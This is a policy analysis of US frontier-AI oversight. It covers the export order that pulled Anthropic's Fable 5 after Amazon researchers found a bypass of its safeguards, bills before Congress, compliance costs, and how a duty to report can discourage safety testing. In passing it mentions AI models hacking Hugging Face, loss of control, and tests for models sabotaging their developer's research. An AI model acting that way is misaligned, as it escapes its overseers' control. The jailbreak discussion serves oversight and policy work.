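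Officials also trusted the company less by then. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

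Semafor reported that the order came partly from a White House suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass, and it was unclear what evidence they had. The government may have had good reasons to keep such intelligence secret, but a company can't address a concern it hasn't heard. Repairing Fable's safeguards also would not have removed a foreign group's access to Mythos.

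### Retesting and the end of the order

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order entirely on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its June 12 statement. Eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

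This is fairly strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a more determined user might have tried it on harder targets, and repeating Amazon's examples cannot show what would have happened. Anthropic also ran the comparisons itself. It reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but that judgment does not settle how much an attacker could have gained from this bypass.

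Anthropic also trained a new filter with the government's help, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That supports Sacks's claim that the company could fix the problem. But the filter also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic then promised the government more information than before:

- designated officials would get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
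- the company would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response so that they could test them;
- officials would see its reports on hostile users before publication;
- it would contribute evaluations and tools that the government could use on other companies' models.

Anthropic also offered computing power and staff for joint research. The promises contain no deadline more precise than "quickly", and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. Early access comes "before broad release", so it might not cover a model the company only uses internally.

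### Acting without agreed criteria

The government and Anthropic could agree on every fact in Amazon's report and still disagree about the order, because they were applying different tests. Officials asked whether someone could get past Fable's safeguards, and by that test the model had failed. Anthropic asked how much an attacker gained by getting past them, and by that test Fable was no more dangerous than products already on sale. Nobody had settled in advance which test would decide whether a model stayed on the market.

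The government's test is very hard for any developer to pass. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that such a standard is unattainable in practice. Officials also did not apply the test to everyone. One told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. This position is coherent if the concern is what a model could do without its safeguards, but it makes the underlying model's strength the deciding factor, and the government knew that strength before the launch.

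After the order, Anthropic began drafting criteria for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first. But it might score high on the last two if it amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws, because that is simple to do and not hard to rediscover. The published draft has no rule for combining the scores. A government could reasonably adopt the categories, but it should decide for itself which scores warrant action, because the companies drafting the criteria sell the models.

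With better criteria, both sides would also have known what evidence to collect. Anthropic had checked the reported capability against other models by the evening of June 12. Under an agreed procedure, CAISI could have repeated that comparison over the weekend, perhaps with Fable restricted in the meantime, and published a short finding.

The letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer has received the model's technology, since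 the weights never leave the company's servers. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a practice Anthropic has warned about.

Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face but called the letter "standardless". One affected company sued on June 23, a week before the order ended. The legal doubts made little practical difference to Anthropic, which took the models down within five hours of receiving the letter.

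Executive Order 14409 states that its own scheme involves no licensing, but Lutnick announced in a post quoted by GovConWire that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The withdrawal does not stop Commerce from sending another such letter.

### The bills before Congress

Four bills would write federal oversight of frontier models into law, but none had been enacted by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares the three recent ones and is the source for several of the terms below.

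| Bill | What developers would have to provide | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (House, July 2026; revised outline in November) | A public safety framework, incident reports and a yearly outside audit; for the largest developers, assessments by licensed verifiers | Development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **SAFE AI Act** (House, outline of November 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and access for government evaluators working inside the company | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger; the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
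| **MONITOR Act** (Senate, December 2026) | Advanced models, for approval before release | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** (Senate, 2025) | Models for testing by the Energy Department, and on request their code, training data and weights | Release by a developer that does not take part |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its July text would close some gaps in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, and so would loss of control of a model. If OpenAI lost control of its models when they hacked Hugging Face, the bill would have required it to report the incident.

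The bill would require the largest developers to submit to continuing assessment by private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would give the regulator unredacted copies, according to PolicyRisk (2026), so federal officials would see more than Illinois officials will.

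*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that, under the July version of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even if the developer uses it only internally. The risk would have to be imminent and catastrophic, and the bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. For cyber weapons, the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available".

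Amazon's report would probably not have met this standard if Anthropic's comparisons are right, since other models offered the same help. But the bill separately exempts information that people can get elsewhere, and only when the source is "other than a foundation model". Government lawyers could argue from this that Congress did not want a model excused because another model offers the same help. Congress should settle the point if it takes up the bill, because this was the central disagreement about Fable.

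Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have blocked new state laws on the same subjects.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators inside a company could see internal models and unfinished tests, which none of the state laws allows. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so the evaluators would not arrive soon.

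Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, requires developers to wait for officials' approval before releasing a model, whereas an emergency power lets them release it unless officials find a danger. An approval rule therefore allows an understaffed agency to delay a model without any evidence against it.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, under which the Energy Department would test models before release. Developers would have to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but the bill sets no score that the model must reach. A developer could still release a model that did badly, so the department would have very good information but little power to act on it.

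### Would approval powers help?

Evaluation results can help even when a government can't block a release. Companies have fixed flaws that CAISI found, and officials can warn hospitals without anyone's permission. Supporters of approval powers argue that information without authority changes nothing, or as Jacobs puts it, "No industry gets to police itself". This is too strong as a general claim, but much stronger as an argument about cases where the only remedy is not to release the model. A developer that has spent billions on training and expects a rival to launch within weeks has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result generously, and an official who only has a right to be told can't stop the release. Anthropic says it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

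Opponents reply that review turns into licensing, and they can point to what happened in June. A person familiar with the matter called the export letter "a de-facto licensing regime" in Axios, and an official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and said its researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. If she is right, the order also hurt security by taking a useful tool away from the people it was meant to protect. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, adds that companies might capture the process so that only a few models get through.

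Supporters of an approval law can answer that the government stopped a model in June without one. It did so with a private letter that gave no reasons, though hundreds of millions of people used the model, by Anthropic's count. The government can therefore intervene in release decisions even without a law giving it approval powers. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a process.

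An export order is drastic and draws protest, so officials will use it rarely, whereas an approval rule would apply to every advanced model. Officials would have reason to delay approval, because they would be blamed for an attack by a model they had approved, while hardly anyone would notice the flaws that went unrepaired during one more test. They might also lack the staff to decide quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for required evaluations, which it says would have real force only once CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release.

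The Fable case supports an emergency power better than it supports approval before release. Government testers had attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch, and apparently nobody objected to the launch date. An approval office with the same results would probably have approved the model, and Amazon's researchers would still have found their bypass a few days later. Approval might be worth the delay for a model whose underlying abilities could do irreversible harm on the first day, or whose weights the developer plans to publish, since nobody can recall published weights. For a model on the company's own servers, officials need to be able to act after release. The law should require them to give written reasons and compare the model with what is already available, and any order should lapse unless they renew it.

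## The cost of reporting and its effect on testing

Neither an emergency order nor an approval rule helps if the developer never ran the test that would have revealed the danger. Reporting takes staff time, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. A bad result can also delay a launch, which is far more expensive, and a company can lower that risk by not running tests that might produce one.

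### What a developer has to build

In the earlier example, a developer's model broke into an imitation network on seven of twenty attempts. To report this result reliably, the developer needs software that logs every run, including the model version, prompts, tools, time limit and transcript. If engineers log only the runs they consider important, nobody can tell a year later whether they made only twenty attempts or picked the most reassuring twenty from a hundred.

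The company also needs a written rule for when a result is reportable, and should settle it before testing starts. Otherwise the people who want to launch the model will already have seen the figure when they decide whether 35% is high enough to report. The company needs a rule for incidents too. New York's deadline starts with a "reasonable belief", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a company that also works in California would be wise to write one rule that satisfies New York.

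An engineer should confirm the numbers in the report, and a security specialist should check that the text doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack. Someone then has to approve the report, preferably a person who is not responsible for the launch date.

Later tests may contradict what the company has reported. Suppose it tells the government in March that the model failed all twenty attempts, and in April an engineer with a better prompt gets seven successes. The company then has to find and correct every report and public document that repeated the first result. The Commerce Department's proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have given companies 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that stopped training large models would have had to keep confirming for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

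Classified testing needs staff with security clearances, and Skadden advised developers in June 2026 to start planning for this. Clearances can take months and normally require US citizenship, which many AI researchers lack.

Mistakes in reporting can have legal consequences. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what a large developer says about complying with its own safety framework. Lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime even if the company volunteers the information, as it would under a voluntary agreement. An honest error is not a crime, but lawyers will still tend to shorten a report because each extra detail could turn out to be wrong.

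### What the paperwork costs

Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart divides the hours among 15 companies and gets 333 each, or about two weeks of one person's work every quarter. But 15 is the top of Commerce's range, so 333 hours is the lowest average consistent with its estimate. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

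Industry groups told Commerce that the 5,000-hour estimate was much too low. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. This would save staff time, but a company that releases a new flagship model every three months could launch several between annual reports.

Other estimates are no firmer. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. ChatGPT answered 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concludes from these and similar answers about two California privacy rules that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The answers for the Commerce rule give him little support, since one is below 333 hours and another is close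 to it. He has better evidence in a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by Congress's auditors, though it found large errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The European figures are harder still to apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats earlier estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. Both estimates cover compliance in general, not just reporting, and they differ widely at frontier scale. For a model that cost €1 billion to develop, 17% is €170 million, more than 400 times the other figure. California's official estimate for a business's first risk assessment under one of its privacy rules was 120 hours, or about $6,800. Most of the businesses covered by that rule handle personal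 data but have never trained a frontier model.

Even Wan's upper figure would be about 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Skilled staff are a tighter limit than money, because the people who can explain how they elicited a model's abilities are usually the ones who run the tests.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, or about $129 million a day. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, each day without them would have cost Anthropic about $13 million. That is about 25 times what Commerce's 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry in a year at the average lawyer's wage that Rinehart quotes. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported Fable's return on July 1, after the government's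 order had kept it off the market since June 12. On the same assumption, those 18 days would have cost about $230 million. The actual loss may have been much smaller, because Anthropic kept its other models available and some customers will have switched to them.

Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains why developers mind even short delays. A frontier model is very expensive to train and earns back a significant part of that cost in its first few months on general release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball concludes that every week of delay shortens this period. This is true if only one company has to wait. If a review delays every leading model by the same four weeks, each still has roughly as long in the lead, although a foreign rival outside the review would gain four weeks on all of them.

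Developers sometimes accept delays without being ordered to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. He called these "costly delays" but gave no figure, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January, Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls this "very substantial" in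 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why a duty to report can reduce testing

If a bad test result leads to an expensive delay, a company can avoid the delay by not running the test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the law professors Polinsky and Shavell (2010) worked out when this happens and whether it can make a duty to disclose worse than no duty.

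In the model, each firm sells a different product and does not know how much harm, *h*, to expect from it. The firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Consumers buy less when they expect more harm, which lowers the firm's profit, π.

First suppose the law makes firms disclose what they know. When a firm publishes nothing, consumers infer that it has not investigated, and they assume average harm, E(*h*). The value of investigating, before subtracting its cost, is

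E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

This is the firm's average profit if it learns the truth, minus its profit if it stays ignorant. In the model it is always positive, because a firm that knows the harm can choose a better price.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. Firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Consumers can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never investigated, so they assume that every silent firm's product is somewhat worse than average. Call the harm they assume *s*. A firm that investigates and finds harm *h* below *s* publishes the result and gains π(*h*) − π(*s*). If it finds anything worse, it stays silent and loses only the cost of the study.

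More firms investigate their products under the voluntary rule, because they can hide the worst findings and have more to gain from showing that a product is safe when consumers distrust firms that disclose nothing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can be better off under either rule, depending on whether the benefit of the extra good findings exceeds the harm from hiding the bad ones. They found no simple condition that predicts which rule is better.

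In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can't repair a product after learning that it is dangerous, whereas a frontier AI developer can retrain its system or add a filter. A test can therefore prevent harm even if the government never hears about it, so losing tests is more serious than in their model. But the social benefit of voluntary disclosure in their model comes from firms publishing more favorable results. A government that wants to warn hospitals needs the unfavorable results, which a voluntary rule lets companies withhold.

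### The example in dollars

Imagine that a developer is considering a study of whether its new model can help someone build a weapon. The study costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. If it does, an early fix is worth $30 million to the firm, which avoids lawsuits and a more expensive repair after launch. Without a duty to report, the study is worth

0.1 × 30 − 2 = $1 million

so the firm runs it. Now suppose that the firm must report a danger, and that the report leads to a delay costing $40 million. The study is then worth

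0.1 × (30 − 40) − 2 = −$3 million

and a firm that cares only about money doesn't run it. The danger remains in the model, and neither the firm nor the government knows.

More generally, if the chance of finding a danger is *p*, the fix is worth *B*, the delay costs *D* and the study costs *c*, the firm tests only if *D* is at most *B* − *c*/*p*. In this example, the firm would tolerate a delay costing up to 30 − 2/0.1, or $10 million. That limit would rise to $26 million if the study had a 50% chance of finding something, and fall below $1.5 million if the chance were 7%. A duty to report therefore most easily discourages searches for unlikely dangers, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

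The firm has less reason to test in this example than in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where information always has some value to the firm. Once the delay costs more than the $30 million fix is worth, the firm would turn down the study even if someone else paid for it.

Real developers also test because they need to know what a model can do in order to sell it, and because many of their staff care about safety. The tests they are most likely to drop are those with little commercial use, such as tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. The state laws make this possible, since they mostly let each developer decide in its own framework which risks of internal use to assess.

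Most of the evidence on whether reporting discourages AI testing is prediction rather than measurement. After the Fable order, the analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research. Anthropic's later conduct suggests the opposite, since it found faults in its own classifiers, delayed launches because of them, and gave outside evaluators more access. But Anthropic chose those delays and can decide when to end them. A company that expects officials to control the length of a delay has more reason to avoid finding faults.

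### Requiring the test as well

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require disclosure, because firms could no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant. In the example, the firm loses $3 million by testing, so it obeys a duty to test only if disobeying costs more than that on average. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $6 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too low even if regulators caught every violation.

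A duty to test also has to define a good test, which is harder. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could meet a vague duty with a weak study that costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the danger. Counting the risk of the same $40 million delay, the weak study would cost the firm $300,000 on average, compared with $3 million for the good one. The firm would choose the weak study and truthfully report that it had tested the model and found nothing.

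Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding specific rules as regulators learn more. For testing, a principle might be that developers must try as hard as a capable attacker would. This is harder to satisfy with a token effort than a fixed list of tests is, but a regulator needs skilled staff to judge whether a developer has met it.

In medicine, the duty to test works better than the duty to report. A company cannot normally sell a new drug in the United States without running trials, so it can't avoid unfavorable results by not testing. Since 2007, federal law has required many trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing the main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported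 at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government had not fined anyone. Drug and device companies had better reporting records than universities and hospitals, which suggests that experienced compliance staff make a difference.

Researchers can count missing clinical trial results because sponsors have to register trials in advance. AI developers could likewise tell a government which evaluations they plan to run, so that officials would notice if any results were missing. A clinical trial takes months or years and involves patients and doctors outside the company, whereas one engineer can run an AI evaluation in an afternoon and change it the next day. Registering every evaluation would therefore be impractical, but developers could reasonably register the main ones they plan before each release.

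### Testers the developer does not control

Outside testers reduce the problem because a firm gains less from ignorance if someone else is likely to find the danger. Suppose in the example that an outside tester would find it later with probability *r*, and the firm would then suffer the $40 million delay without the benefit of an early fix. Not testing would then cost the firm an average of 0.1 × *r* × $40 million, or *r* × $4 million. If *r* is above 75%, this is more than the $3 million the firm loses by testing, so it tests. If late discovery costs $80 million, perhaps because the model is already on sale and has to be withdrawn, *r* only has to be above 37.5%.

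*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants evaluators inside AI companies to have the same access as employees. Anthropic has already let in staff from METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with such access could notice if a company quietly dropped a planned study, which a tester who receives only the finished model could not.

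But Anthropic invited these evaluators and could presumably dismiss them. Licensed testers would need agreed methods and a licensing body. The Institute for Security and Technology found that measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions were far less developed in OpenAI's proposed federal framework than its provisions for overriding state law. Until those methods and institutions exist, mandatory outside testing might produce many certificates but reveal little.

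### Protection for prompt reports

A company may also run the test and hide the result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of discovering what a firm knows, since it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Employees who speak up improve that chance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compares. The government can also encourage companies to report promptly by promising not to punish those that do.

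For fifty years, US aviation has had a body other than the regulator collect pilots' safety reports. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after making the same mistake about their approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

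NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident. The scheme had collected about two million reports by the mid-2020s, which is strong evidence that people report more when they trust the recipient and don't fear punishment, though we can't tell from that number how many crashes the reports prevented.

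Much of this would not carry over to AI. Pilots report mistakes they have already noticed, so their reports don't depend on anyone paying for a $2 million study. An anonymous report is also hard to trace to one of hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas a description of an unreleased model's abilities could easily identify which of a handful of companies built it. NASA's scheme protects pilots from punishment but does not protect airlines from the cost of grounding an unsafe aircraft. In the AI example, the whole $40 million comes from delay, so a promise not to fine the company would not reduce it.

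The chemical industry is a closer comparison because the companies held the studies themselves. A 1976 law requires US chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files and handed over what they should already have reported. The penalties were $6,000 for most late studies and $15,000 for studies of effects on people, up to $1 million per company. The law otherwise allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day. More than 120 companies joined and submitted more than 10,000 studies.

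These companies had evidently kept testing despite the duty to report, but they had left a great deal of what they found unreported. Some had probably judged in good faith that a study fell short of "substantial risk", so the total mixes alarming findings with marginal ones. It also excludes studies that companies avoided running. Late reports are less useful for AI than for chemicals. People may use a chemical for decades, so a study that arrives ten years late can still protect them, whereas a ten-year-old evaluation of an AI model would mainly be of historical interest. AI developers should therefore receive protection only if they report within days, and governments should avoid repeated amnesties, which would give companies a reason to wait for the next one.

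### Limits on delay

If delay discourages testing, the most direct remedy is to limit the delay. Suppose each week of delay costs the firm in the example $5 million, so its $40 million delay lasts eight weeks. A two-week limit would cut the cost to $10 million, the most the firm will tolerate. A strict limit could force officials to let a dangerous model go ahead, so they would need to be able to extend it if they could show evidence of serious danger. The firm would take possible extensions into account, but it would have less to fear from finding a problem it could fix quickly.

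A delay can discourage a developer from testing only if a bad result would make the delay longer. If every advanced model has to wait four weeks, a developer loses those weeks whether or not it looks for dangers, so the wait gives it no reason to avoid looking. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 work partly like this fixed wait, because they depend on a model's hacking ability as measured by the government's benchmark rather than on what the developer has reported.

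A fixed wait also delays models that turn out to be harmless. Developers would probably prefer a system that delays only models with bad results. That would mean less delay overall, but it would also give developers the strongest reason not to look for bad results.

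## Trade secrets and commercial confidentiality

A developer can lose money if a competitor reads its evaluation report. American law treats information as a trade secret if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Some of what an evaluation report contains easily fits that definition. Other parts would embarrass the developer without helping a competitor, and companies have an incentive to present those as trade secrets too.

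### What a rival could learn

In the report on the simulated network, the model broke in on seven of twenty attempts. That score is of little use to a competitor, who can run a similar test once the model is on sale. A competitor would learn more from how the developer achieved it. If the report shows that the model succeeded twice before extra training on a certain kind of practice task and seven times afterwards, a rival knows which practice tasks to build. Dated results for successive versions can reveal nearly as much, because a sudden jump in one skill shows that something the company did in those weeks worked. A rival could also train its own model on the test transcripts, which is one reason developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

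News of an unreleased capability helps a rival even if the report doesn't explain how the developer achieved it. Laboratories skip some lines of research because they may fail, and a credible report that a competitor's model now works unattended for days removes much of that doubt. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a model's family could alert rivals to a new pretraining run well before release, and that describing how staff use models internally could expose the company's research workflow.

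A developer that offers the government a model under Executive Order 14409 also tells officials roughly when its trusted partners will get it. A rival that learned this date could launch a week earlier or cut its prices. A rival's sales staff could also use a list of those partners, or of the developer's largest customers, to decide whom to call.

Known weaknesses are a harder case. A competitor could certainly use the news that a filter misses one harmful request in fifty, but so could a customer choosing between two products. Secrecy about a weakness therefore protects the developer from its own customers as well as from its rivals. (It also keeps the weakness from attackers, which is a better reason.)

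Most of this information loses its value quickly. A release date is worthless to a rival once the model is released, and a capability score becomes worthless soon after. A training method may stay valuable until someone else rediscovers it, which could take years. Few of the legal protections below account for how long a secret stays valuable.

### How it could reach a competitor

Anyone can request federal records under FOIA, including an AI developer's competitors. Companies already use the law to study one another. Law professor Margaret Kwoka found in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) that commercial requesters sent about three-quarters of the requests the Food and Drug Administration received.

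Trade secrets are probably more likely to leak through people than through documents. Few people can interpret a frontier evaluation, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. An official who leaves for a rival developer may take no files but will remember which approaches worked. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and federal ethics rules mainly limit former officials' lobbying of their old agencies.

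Contractors and outside evaluators hold sensitive material too. METR (2026), the nonprofit that tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public models. In May, someone probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

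A partner with early access may be a competitor. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable bypass, sells its own AI models. Many of the companies best placed to repair software with a covered frontier model, such as cloud providers, also sell their own. What they may do with the information they gain depends mainly on their contracts.

Litigation can also expose confidential information. If a state sues a developer over a false report, the report becomes evidence. Judges can restrict confidential documents to the lawyers and their experts, but papers filed in support of a motion usually become public unless the judge agrees to seal them.

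None of these routes is new to the industry. Researchers move directly between the leading laboratories, and each researcher knows far more about training methods than an evaluation report contains. Sharing ordinary test results with an agency adds some risk, but little by comparison. The risk is larger for source code, training data and plans for future models.

### American secrecy law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is dismissal and a fine or up to a year in prison. Prosecutors rarely bring charges under the act. It applies to someone "being an officer or employee", which seems to exclude former employees, and it doesn't cover most contractors. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act, although they can ask a court to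 stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure. If a former official joined a rival, the developer would have to rely on ordinary trade secret law and prove that the official used a particular secret rather than general experience.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs whether an agency must release a record on request. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information obtained from a person. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamps, and the Court sided with a grocers' association that opposed the release. It held that information is confidential at least where its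 owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

The Court's standard is generous to AI developers. A company meets it if it never publishes its failed safety tests and gets a written promise of confidentiality before sending them to CAISI, whether or not a rival could use them. In effect, a company can make an embarrassing result confidential the same way it does a training recipe, by habitually keeping it private.

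The exemption still has two limits. First, since 2016 FOIA has also required agencies to release records unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a dispute over a drug company's trial data, a federal appeals court read this to mean harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the test that *Argus Leader* removed. Second, the exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government. If CAISI's own staff run the model 300 times, the government has produced the results, and the exemption would protect them only to the extent that they reveal something the company supplied. Other exemptions, such as the one for classified information, might still apply.

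### What the government may do with a submitted secret

Keeping a company's secret from the public doesn't stop the government from using it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main case on such use. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the EPA health, safety and environmental data that had cost it more than $23 million. The EPA wanted to use the data when judging other companies' applications and to publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

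The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

- Before October 1972 the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the EPA would keep the data to itself, and no claim.
- From then until September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Using or disclosing those data could be a taking.
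- After that, the law told applicants in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for the right to sell its products, so it again had no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was compensation. It could not stop the disclosure.

For a developer negotiating with CAISI, the wording of the agreement therefore matters more than the constitutional principle. Suppose the company explains its elicitation method and CAISI later uses it to test a rival's model. The company has a good argument for compensation if the agreement limited the method to the company's own models, but not if it allowed wider use, because the company then traded the secret away. Executive Order 14409 does not set these limits, and the framework that should contain them is unpublished.

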